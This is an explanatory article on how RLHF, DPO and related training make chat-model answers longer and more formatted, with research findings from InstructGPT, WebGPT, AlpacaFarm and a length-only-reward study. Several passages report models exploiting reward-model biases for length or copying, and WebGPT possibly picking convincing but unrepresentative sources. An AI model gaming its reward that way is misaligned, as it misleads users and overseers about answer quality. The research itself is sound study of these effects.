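# Why reinforcement learning changes how chat models write: longer and more organised answers than supervised tuning gives

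## Two ways of training a chat model, and what counts as style

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained further to answer requests instead of merely continuing text. Most developers do this in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Later stages use judgements about which of two answers is better, or rewards for answers that pass a check. These later stages tend to make answers longer and add lists, headings and bold text where the SFT model wrote plain paragraphs. However, the model also learns style from the example answers in SFT, and some kinds of reinforcement learning (training a model on scores for its own outputs) make answers shorter.

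Two answers from Tülu 3 show the change. Tülu 3 is a set of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released in 2024, with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage of training. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes the 70-billion-parameter version's answers to "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" from two of those stages. After SFT, the answer is four paragraphs of prose, about 290 words, with no lists or bold words. It starts with a definition, then covers the difficulty of writing reward functions by hand, the advantages of human feedback, and finally costs and applications.

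After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the answer is about 550 words long. It has two paragraphs of introduction, a numbered list of five points, and then two bold lines, "Applications" and "Challenges", with four items under each. Every item in all three lists starts with a bold label. The information is similar, as Lambert notes, but the second answer adds a few things, including a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

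One pair of answers illustrates the change but doesn't show how often it happens. The pair is still notable because the answer after DPO was nearly twice as long, even though the developers had already modified this DPO stage to limit length.

### The stages and their loss functions

Every stage of training adjusts a probability distribution over answers. We write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. The model writes token by token, so this probability is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

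Pretraining comes first. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up broad knowledge but no reliable habit of answering questions. SFT keeps the prediction task and changes the text: developers collect prompts with good answers and minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

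Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the example answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The sum normally leaves out the prompt's tokens, since the model doesn't need to learn to write prompts. A token with probability 0.5 under the model adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

A model that fitted its examples perfectly would use each feature of style as often as the examples do. If three in ten example answers to a certain kind of question contained a bulleted list, about three in ten of the model's answers would too. Its answers would also vary in length as the examples do, because each example ends with a token that marks the end of the answer, and the model learns to predict where that token comes.

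The next ingredient is preference data. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT, which used some 13,000 prompts. For a further 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, with six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The data is noisy, as these contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

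Many later developers replaced the contractors with a language model that rates answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and one of the lower-rated answers, picked at random, became the rejected one. None of the four criteria mentions length or layout, so any tendency for the chosen answers to use more bold labels must have come indirectly, from GPT-4o's ratings or from the habits of the models that wrote the better-rated answers.

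To train on comparisons, developers need a formula that links them to scores, and most use the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

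A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs one number, and it trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the pairs. Nothing in the loss records why a rater preferred an answer. Whatever separates chosen from rejected answers on average, whether accuracy or layout, can raise the score.

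Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chat model to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward over the training prompts, for answers $y$ that the model itself writes. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, and so also limits how far style can drift. According to *Direct Preference Optimization*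 (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the KL penalty keeps the model to the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

Most early RLHF optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely, while limiting the size of each update. The cycle repeats with new answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage and needed no human labels.

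PPO is costly, since it keeps several models running at once and has to generate text throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best possible model $\pi^*$ takes each answer's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ only rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can be solved for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward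 model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The one new symbol, $\rho_\theta(y)$, is an answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model, so it measures how much more likely that answer has become since training began. At the start, the ratio is one for both answers and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the chosen answer has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss is 0.626. Pushing the two further apart can still reduce it much further.

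DPO is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The model learns from a fixed list of pairs, much as in SFT, and does not write answers or receive scores during training. DPO has the same objective as RLHF, however, and the term "preference optimisation" covers both. Their results can also be close. In a comparison by Lambert and colleagues, PPO, with little tuning, scored slightly below DPO on average across benchmarks. It took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one.

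Tülu 3 used length-normalised DPO, a variant that divides each of the two log ratios by the number of tokens in the answer. In plain DPO each log ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long answer can build up a large total from tiny changes to each token. Dividing by length removes that advantage, but if the chosen answers in the training pairs are longer and more structured than the rejected ones, the loss still favours longer and more structured writing. That may be why the second Tülu answer grew.

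The last stage in the Tülu 3 recipe is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the KL-penalised objective and replaces the reward model with a program:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $v(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\alpha$ is a constant, which Lambert and colleagues set to 10. Half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems, and the other half were instructions with a condition that a program can test, such as an exact number of paragraphs. The reward doesn't depend on a rater's taste, although a condition about paragraphs does dictate some layout.

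Tülu 3's scores on AlpacaEval 2 suggest that its conversational manner changed most during DPO. The benchmark uses an automatic judge to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, then corrects the win rate for answer length. The 70-billion-parameter model's corrected win rate was 26.3% after SFT, 49.6% after DPO and 49.8% after RLVR.

### Single tokens and whole answers

SFT and preference optimisation treat an answer's layout differently. If an example answer contains a numbered list, SFT makes the "1." more likely at that position, as it does with every other token in the example. It does not score the list as good or bad. In preference optimisation, as Lambert explains, the unit is the whole response. The answer gets one score, or one place in a comparison, and training spreads the credit over all of its tokens. Training can therefore directly reward properties of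 the whole answer, such as having five bold labels or filling a screen.

Preference optimisation also teaches the model what to avoid. SFT makes other answers less likely only because probabilities have to sum to one. The DPO update directly makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. Rafailov and colleagues show that both effects are weighted more heavily when the model currently ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. Features that the two answers share roughly cancel out. If both are polite and only one has headings, the model learns partly from the headings.

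A model trained by imitation repeats things about as often as they appear in its training data, and developers often do not want that. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. Preference training selects from what the model can already produce. If raters tend to prefer bulleted lists, the same training that can make a misconception rare can make those lists nearly universal.

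Comparisons also constrain a model less than examples do. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives a small illustration with three possible answers, in which the data contains only a preference for the first over the second. The SFT loss reaches its minimum only when the model gives the first answer every time. The DPO loss can also reach its minimum when the model gives the first answer 20% of the time, the second never, and the third, which is not in the data, 80% of the time. Real training stops well before any such limit (Tülu 3 went through its pairs once), so the illustration shows only what the loss permits. Still, DPO can in principle move a model towards answers unlike any in its data, including ones longer than every chosen answer. PPO can do this more directly, because the model keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them, however far they have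 moved from the answers that raters saw.

Moving from SFT to DPO usually changes the training data as well as the loss function. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 was trained with DPO on about 334,000 pairs, and many of the answers in them came from other companies' models. Some of the bold labels in the second answer may come from those models, and Tülu might equally have picked them up through SFT on the same text. Separating the effect of the loss from the effect of the data takes a controlled experiment rather than a comparison of two checkpoints.

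### Style as something to count

In these experiments, style means how an answer presents its information: its length, formatting, tone and recurring words. Lambert uses "chattiness" for a similar set of features, including longer responses, heavy use of Markdown (the plain-text code for headings, bold and lists), emojis and bullet points. Researchers can count most of these features. The two Tülu answers compare as follows.

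| Feature | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | about 290 | about 550 |
| List items | 0 | 13 |
| Bold labels | 0 | 15 |
| Markdown headings | 0 | 0 |
| Emojis and exclamation marks | 0 | 0 |

The row for headings shows that the result depends on the counting rule. The second answer has two section titles, but they are bold lines, so a script that searches for Markdown's heading symbol would miss them. Measures of length vary too, because most studies count tokens, and the number of tokens in a text depends on the model's vocabulary. Counts per answer can also differ from counts per hundred words. If a model writes twice as much at the same density of bold text, each answer will have twice as many bold phrases, though the number per hundred words stays the same.

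Tone and vocabulary are harder to measure because somebody has to choose what to look for. A researcher can measure tone by listing markers, such as apologies, compliments to the user or hedges like "perhaps", and counting how many answers contain them. The usual measure of vocabulary is a word's frequency per thousand or per million words, compared with its frequency in some other body of text.

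A count also doesn't separate style from content cleanly. Some of the second answer's 260 extra words add information that the first lacks, so the difference isn't only in presentation. Lambert goes further and argues that style is tied to the information itself. Counts are still useful because two people who apply the same rule to the same answers will get the same number, whereas they might disagree about whether an answer is "verbose" or "well organised".

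Two causes may explain why these counts rise after preference optimisation. The first, which Lambert gives for length, is that raters on average prefer longer and more complete-looking answers, so the training data favours them. The second is that optimisation turns a slight preference in the comparisons into a large change in what the model writes.

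## 2019–2022: longer answers in the first models trained on human preferences

Some evidence for both causes comes from OpenAI's first experiments with human preferences. Those models mostly wrote short summaries, which left no room for headings or long lists, but the researchers compared them with supervised models and described in detail how people judged the outputs.

### Copying in the first summarisers

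In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either happily or with vivid description. In the other two, it summarised news articles or posts from the discussion site Reddit. For each input, a labeller (a person paid to judge the model's writing) picked the best of four outputs. The researchers then used these choices for RLHF with PPO.

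Teaching a model style took little data. Labellers preferred continuations from the model trained on only 5,000 choices to the original model's 88% of the time when the target style was happy and 86% when it was descriptive. Training on four times as much data made almost no difference.

The summarisers trained on 60,000 choices learned to copy, which the researchers hadn't intended. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred the model's summary to a human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. Only a baseline that copied the source's first three sentences beat the model on both tasks.

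Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for the labellers' preference for copied text. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When they checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, against 8 and 19 for a supervised model. That doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copied text to human summaries. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a sign of accuracy because this takes much less time than checking each claim.

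Length played no part here, because every summary had to end between 55 and 75 tokens. But the same process could have produced longer answers if labellers had treated length as a sign of quality. When reinforcement learning began from a model already trained on human-written summaries, the copying rates were only 6% and 30%, so the model partly kept what it had learned from supervised training.

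### Longer summaries and the first correction for length

A year later, several of the same researchers tried again with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from models trained with SFT on Reddit summaries and collected about 65,000 comparisons. The copying did not recur, and by one measure of overlap with the post, the 6.7-billion-parameter model copied slightly less after RLHF (46%) than after SFT (49%).

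Instead, the summaries got longer. The task set a limit of 48 tokens, and the researchers used only human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens for SFT, partly to limit the effect of length. The RLHF models moved towards the top of that range. For one post in the paper, in which a man asks for tips for a first date at the beach, the human summary has 21 words, the SFT model's has 25 and the RLHF model's has 28. The extra words include an unnecessary "Thanks!" as well as some useful details, such as that he will be cycling there.

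The clearest figures come from summaries of news articles, which neither model had trained on. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries averaged 127 characters after SFT and 175 after RLHF, an increase of 38%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's average rose 20%, from 138 to 166.

This made the main result harder to interpret. Labellers preferred the larger RLHF model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, but some of that might only have been a preference for length. Stiennon and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a choice between two options, to the labellers' decisions. It had two inputs, which models had written the two summaries and how their lengths compared:

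$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\Big).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are scores for the two models, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ measures how much labellers favour the longer one. If $\gamma$ were 1, a model that made its summaries 20% longer would raise its win rate from 65% to 69%. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero, which leaves an estimate of the win rate between summaries of the same length.

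Correcting for length lowered the win rate against human summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of the larger RLHF model's advantage over its SFT counterpart.

But the correction can't separate padding from useful content. Labellers also rated summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and the RLHF models beat the SFT models on all four, most clearly on coverage. A summary that covers more of a post usually needs more words, so removing the effect of length probably removes some real quality too. Stiennon and colleagues accepted that how to balance brevity and coverage is partly arbitrary.

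The researchers also found that the reward model had a stronger length bias than the labellers. Some labellers improved summaries with small edits, and others chose between the old and new versions. When the edit made a summary longer, people and the larger reward model both preferred the new version about 89% of the time. When it made the summary shorter, people still preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). In another test, the same model preferred a post's title to that title written twice only 58% of the time.

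The labellers and the reward model both slightly favoured longer summaries. Given two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, the labellers chose the longer one 57% of the time, and the reward model scored the longer one higher 60% of the time. PPO trains on the reward model's scores rather than the labellers' judgements.

### How labellers compared answers

All of these results depend on how the labellers worked. In the 2019 experiments, the data-labelling company Scale AI supplied the workers, who learned the task from a few lines of instructions and some example comparisons. New outputs arrived continuously while the model was training, which made it hard to catch careless work in time. Labellers agreed with one another on the best of four outputs 38% to 46% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and random choices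 would have agreed 25% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by sending comparisons in large batches and working closely with the labellers. They paid by the hour, trained each person on shared examples, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

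*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and answers questions with references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The 56 contractors, who generally had university degrees, had an even more elaborate task and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. In the full procedure, they judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well each claim was supported, and then rated the two answers on several criteria. Training used only the last rating, for overall usefulness.

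For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for their ability to recognise sensitive content. Before ranking the answers to a prompt, the contractors scored each one from 1 to 7. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons.

| Project | Task | Agreement between labellers | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Pick the best of four | 38–46% | 25% |
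| Stiennon and colleagues | Compare two summaries | 72% | 50% |
| Nakano and colleagues | Compare two answers with references | 73% | about 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rank four to nine answers | 72.6% | about 50% |

In the three later projects, a second labeller would have disagreed with the first in about one comparison in four. Many of these comparisons were close, so a visible difference such as length might easily have decided them. Higher agreement wouldn't rule out this influence, because labellers who use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, will agree with one another more often.

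Anthropic, another AI company, gave crowdworkers a simpler task when training the assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). According to a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), the crowdworkers saw two responses and marked the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the less harmful one.

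### Instructions that favoured fuller answers, and instructions against padding

In the descriptive writing task, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to judge both the quantity and the vividness of physical details. Continuations had to stop within 24 tokens, so the model could only add detail by fitting more into the same length. Without that limit, the easiest way to add detail would have been to write more.

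Stiennon and colleagues asked for brevity in summaries but gave it a low priority. Their instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance, and being short and to the point came fifth, after capturing the essence of the post, being clear, being accurate and serving the post's purpose. A longer summary has an advantage in capturing the essence, since it can include more of what matters.

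The order of priorities in *WebGPT* favoured fuller answers more clearly. Labellers were to consider first whether an answer contained unsupported claims, then whether it answered the core question, and then whether it gave additional helpful information, which didn't have to answer the question directly. Irrelevant information came last, although labellers could give it more weight in extreme cases. An answer with several interesting but marginal facts could therefore gain more on the third criterion than it lost on the last.

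The plainest instruction against padding comes from InstructGPT's final evaluation, for which Ouyang and colleagues told labellers that a helpful answer is not "overly long or rambling" and does not repeat information from the question. The instructions changed over the project, and when labellers were producing the training data, their first priority was helpfulness to the user. It isn't clear how strongly they discouraged padding at that stage.

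These instructions show what labellers had reason to reward, but not how much any instruction affected the models. Measuring that would take an experiment in which two groups judged the same answers under different instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the exact effect of different instructions needed more study.

### Hedging and an authoritative tone

One instruction does seem to have changed how InstructGPT wrote. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote nearly 100 words. It first wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed factors that might matter, including the distance between the cannonball and the pumpkin at the moment of impact, even though that distance is zero. It gave the most likely outcome,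 that the cannonball would destroy the pumpkin, only at the end.

The researchers suspected that this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Labellers may then have preferred answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score hedging highly whether or not the question was uncertain. The evidence is weak, since the researchers picked the example to illustrate the problem and inferred the cause without testing it.

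The SFT data makes imitation a less likely explanation for the length of such answers. The example answers that contractors wrote for their own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer. The example answers to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, with a median of 39. The pumpkin answer is longer than at least three-quarters of the examples in either group. The comparison is rough because many of the prompts asked for something brief, such as a classification.

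Nakano and colleagues noticed that WebGPT's answers sounded more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because they cited sources, and worried that people would rely on them too much. They also warned that the training encouraged the model to choose references that labellers would find convincing, even if they didn't represent the evidence fairly.

The best version of WebGPT used no reinforcement learning. It generated 64 answers with the SFT model and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Labellers preferred these answers to single answers from the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained with PPO. The paper gives no figures for answer length, but OpenAI released nearly 20,000 of the comparisons, and later researchers used them to study length.

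Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far training had moved it. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the divergence. KL divergence covers every kind of change, not only style, but pursuing higher scores does leave increasing room for style to drift. Anthropic also updated its models about once a week with new feedback, so crowdworkers were repeatedly judging answers that earlier rounds of preference training had shaped. Anthropic's comparison data, like OpenAI's Reddit data, later became standard material for experiments with DPO.

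### Length as a side effect

By late 2022, researchers at OpenAI knew that preference training could make answers longer, but they mostly treated this as a side effect of a method that worked. Stiennon and colleagues called length a confounding factor, corrected for it and found that most of the improvement remained. Ouyang and colleagues listed long hedging answers among InstructGPT's "simple mistakes", and expected that data aimed at such failures could greatly reduce them. The abstract of the paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mentions analyses of calibration and competing objectives, but not of length or layout.

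This was a reasonable view of the evidence on summaries. But in the Reddit task, the longest permitted summary was only twice the length of the shortest one in the SFT data. InstructGPT's answers could run to 1,000 tokens, so length could affect the ratings much more.

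## 2023: how much of the improvement was length

In 2023, university researchers began to repeat RLHF on openly available models and publish detailed measurements. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) first trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with SFT on 10,000 example answers. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of the SFT model's answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to test several kinds of preference training, including PPO.

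The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, while the PPO model's averaged 683 after 40 training steps. By 200 steps, the PPO model's average had fallen to 496. Crowdworkers compared each model's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They preferred the SFT model's answers 44% of the time and the PPO model's 55% of the time.

The layout of at least some answers changed too. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model named them in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list and explained each cause. The crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. Dubois and colleagues also built a pool of automatic judges by giving 13 different prompts to OpenAI's models. These judges chose the longer answer 64% of the time and the one with a list 63% of the time.

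Length also affected a comparison with ChatGPT. The researchers asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and the answers averaged 333. Crowdworkers preferred them to text-davinci-003's answers 53% of the time, slightly less often than they preferred the much smaller PPO model's. In a similar automatic evaluation with no length limit, ChatGPT's win rate was 89% and the PPO model's was 44%.

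Two of the other methods help to show where the extra length came from. The first, which had worked best for WebGPT, was to keep whichever of several SFT answers the reward model scored highest. The kept answers averaged 479 characters when chosen from four, 565 from 16 and 680 from 128. Selection by the reward model could therefore more than double the length without further training of the chat model.

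In the second test, the researchers gave the SFT model more supervised training, this time on the answers that crowdworkers had chosen. The average length rose only to 371 characters, and the win rate against text-davinci-003 fell to 38%. PPO made answers much longer than imitation did, although both started from the same model and used the same comparisons. The test isn't perfectly controlled, because PPO also used 20,000 more prompts.

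Dubois and colleagues couldn't tell whether the PPO model had improved in more important ways, such as accuracy, or whether its higher win rate came mostly from longer answers.

### Sorting answers by length

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way To Go*, tried to measure how much of the improvement was due to length. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using PPO on three preference datasets with very different kinds of label. The first was the WebGPT comparisons released by OpenAI. The second came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the answer with more votes counted as the chosen one. In the third, RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the prompt for the rejected one included an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

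| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Mean tokens after SFT | Mean tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Contractors | 19,600 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack Exchange | Users' votes | 100,000 | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | Contrasting prompts | 40,000 | 59 | 94 |

Answers grew on all three datasets, and so did their scores from the reward model. To separate the two changes, the researchers compared only answers of similar length. They sorted the SFT and PPO models' answers into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin, they subtracted the SFT answers' average score from the PPO answers' average score. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

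$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\big).$$

NRG stands for non-length reward gain. Here $n_b$ is the number of answers from both models in bin $b$, $N$ is the total across all bins, and the two $\bar r_b$ terms are the models' average scores in bin $b$. Dividing NRG by the total rise in average score gives the share of the improvement that length doesn't explain.

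Suppose, for example, that each model writes 100 answers, and each answer goes into either a short bin or a long one.

| Model | Short answers | Long answers | Overall average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80, average score 0 | 20, average score 1 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 20, average score 0.1 | 80, average score 1.1 | 0.9 |

The average score rises by 0.7, but within each bin the PPO model's answers score only 0.1 higher. NRG is therefore 0.1, and its share of the gain is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The other 86% comes from writing more long answers, which already scored well before PPO.

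On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that, or 2%, remained when Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length. The share that remained was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. They suggest two reasons why length mattered less on Stack Exchange. The SFT model's answers there were already close to the maximum length, so PPO had little room to extend them, and technical questions may depend more on qualities other than length.

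The 2% figure is rough, because PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length bins contained many answers from both models. The researchers therefore repeated the test with three times the KL penalty, which kept the WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack Exchange, so length still explained most of the gain on the first two datasets.

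Like Stiennon and colleagues' correction for length, the test attributes to length some real improvements, such as useful extra detail. The scores come from the reward model, so a rise of 0.82 doesn't by itself mean a person would find the answers better.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then removed the learned reward model and trained with a reward that depended only on the number of tokens:

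$$r_{\text{len}}(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the length of answer $y$ and $L$ is a target length, which the researchers set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 78 tokens gets a reward of 0.5 and one of 156 gets the maximum of 1. The reward falls for answers longer than the target. The prompt doesn't appear in the formula, so an irrelevant answer of the right length gets as much reward as a good one. Only the KL penalty, which the researchers left in place, kept the model's text sensible.

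They compared the results using AlpacaFarm's approach, in which a pool of automatic judges chooses between two answers, with 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
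| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by two points, so the length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, while the length-only reward is a formula that counts tokens.

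In a direct comparison of the two PPO models, the judges preferred the length-only model's answers 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD, close to a tie, and 43% of the time on Stack Exchange. The learned reward model did add something on Stack Exchange, where length explained the least. The near-tie on WebGPT is all the more surprising because ordinary PPO wrote answers almost twice as long and should have won easily if the judges had simply rewarded length.

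The last row of the table shows a baseline for which the researchers had the SFT model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than the length-only model's, but their win rates were much lower, at 48% and 52%. Training on length alone must therefore have changed something about the answers besides their length.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out the easiest ways to write more. A model could reach the target by repeating itself, but the SFT model would rarely write such text, so the penalty would be high. Adding description or further points keeps the answer closer to what the SFT model might have written. The results fit this explanation, since removing the penalty made answers on WebGPT and RLCD even longer, and they won less often. But the researchers didn't count which features changed, so it remains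 a hypothesis.

Rewarding only length may also produce more examples, caveats and side topics, because the model has to fill the space with something plausible. Given a WebGPT prompt about why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model answered with a single sentence about muscle memory. After ordinary PPO, the answer also covered discomfort, safety, personal choice, medical conditions and possible treatments.

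### Why long answers scored well

The preference data slightly favoured longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack Exchange and 63.1% on RLCD. These figures are close to the 57% that Stiennon and colleagues found among labellers of summaries in 2020.

The reward models' scores followed length much more closely. Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and score within each set. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means the score rises in a straight line with length. The correlations averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD. *Loose lips sink ships*, also from 2023, describes a similar pattern in a different dataset. Across 4,000 answers, a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness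 comparisons tended to give longer answers higher scores.

A weak preference for longer answers in the data can lead to a strong correlation between length and score if the reward model learns little else. The correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes along with length, not how many points an extra sentence earns, so a small bonus for length will dominate if the model can't otherwise tell good answers from bad ones. The WebGPT reward model mostly couldn't. It agreed with the labels on new pairs 61.5% of the time, only six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

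To find out how this happened, the researchers followed individual pairs during training. They trained each reward model for five passes through its data and, after each of the last four, recorded the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. They then averaged these differences for each pair. A large positive average means that the model had firmly learned the label, and a large negative one means that, on average, it scored the rejected answer much higher.

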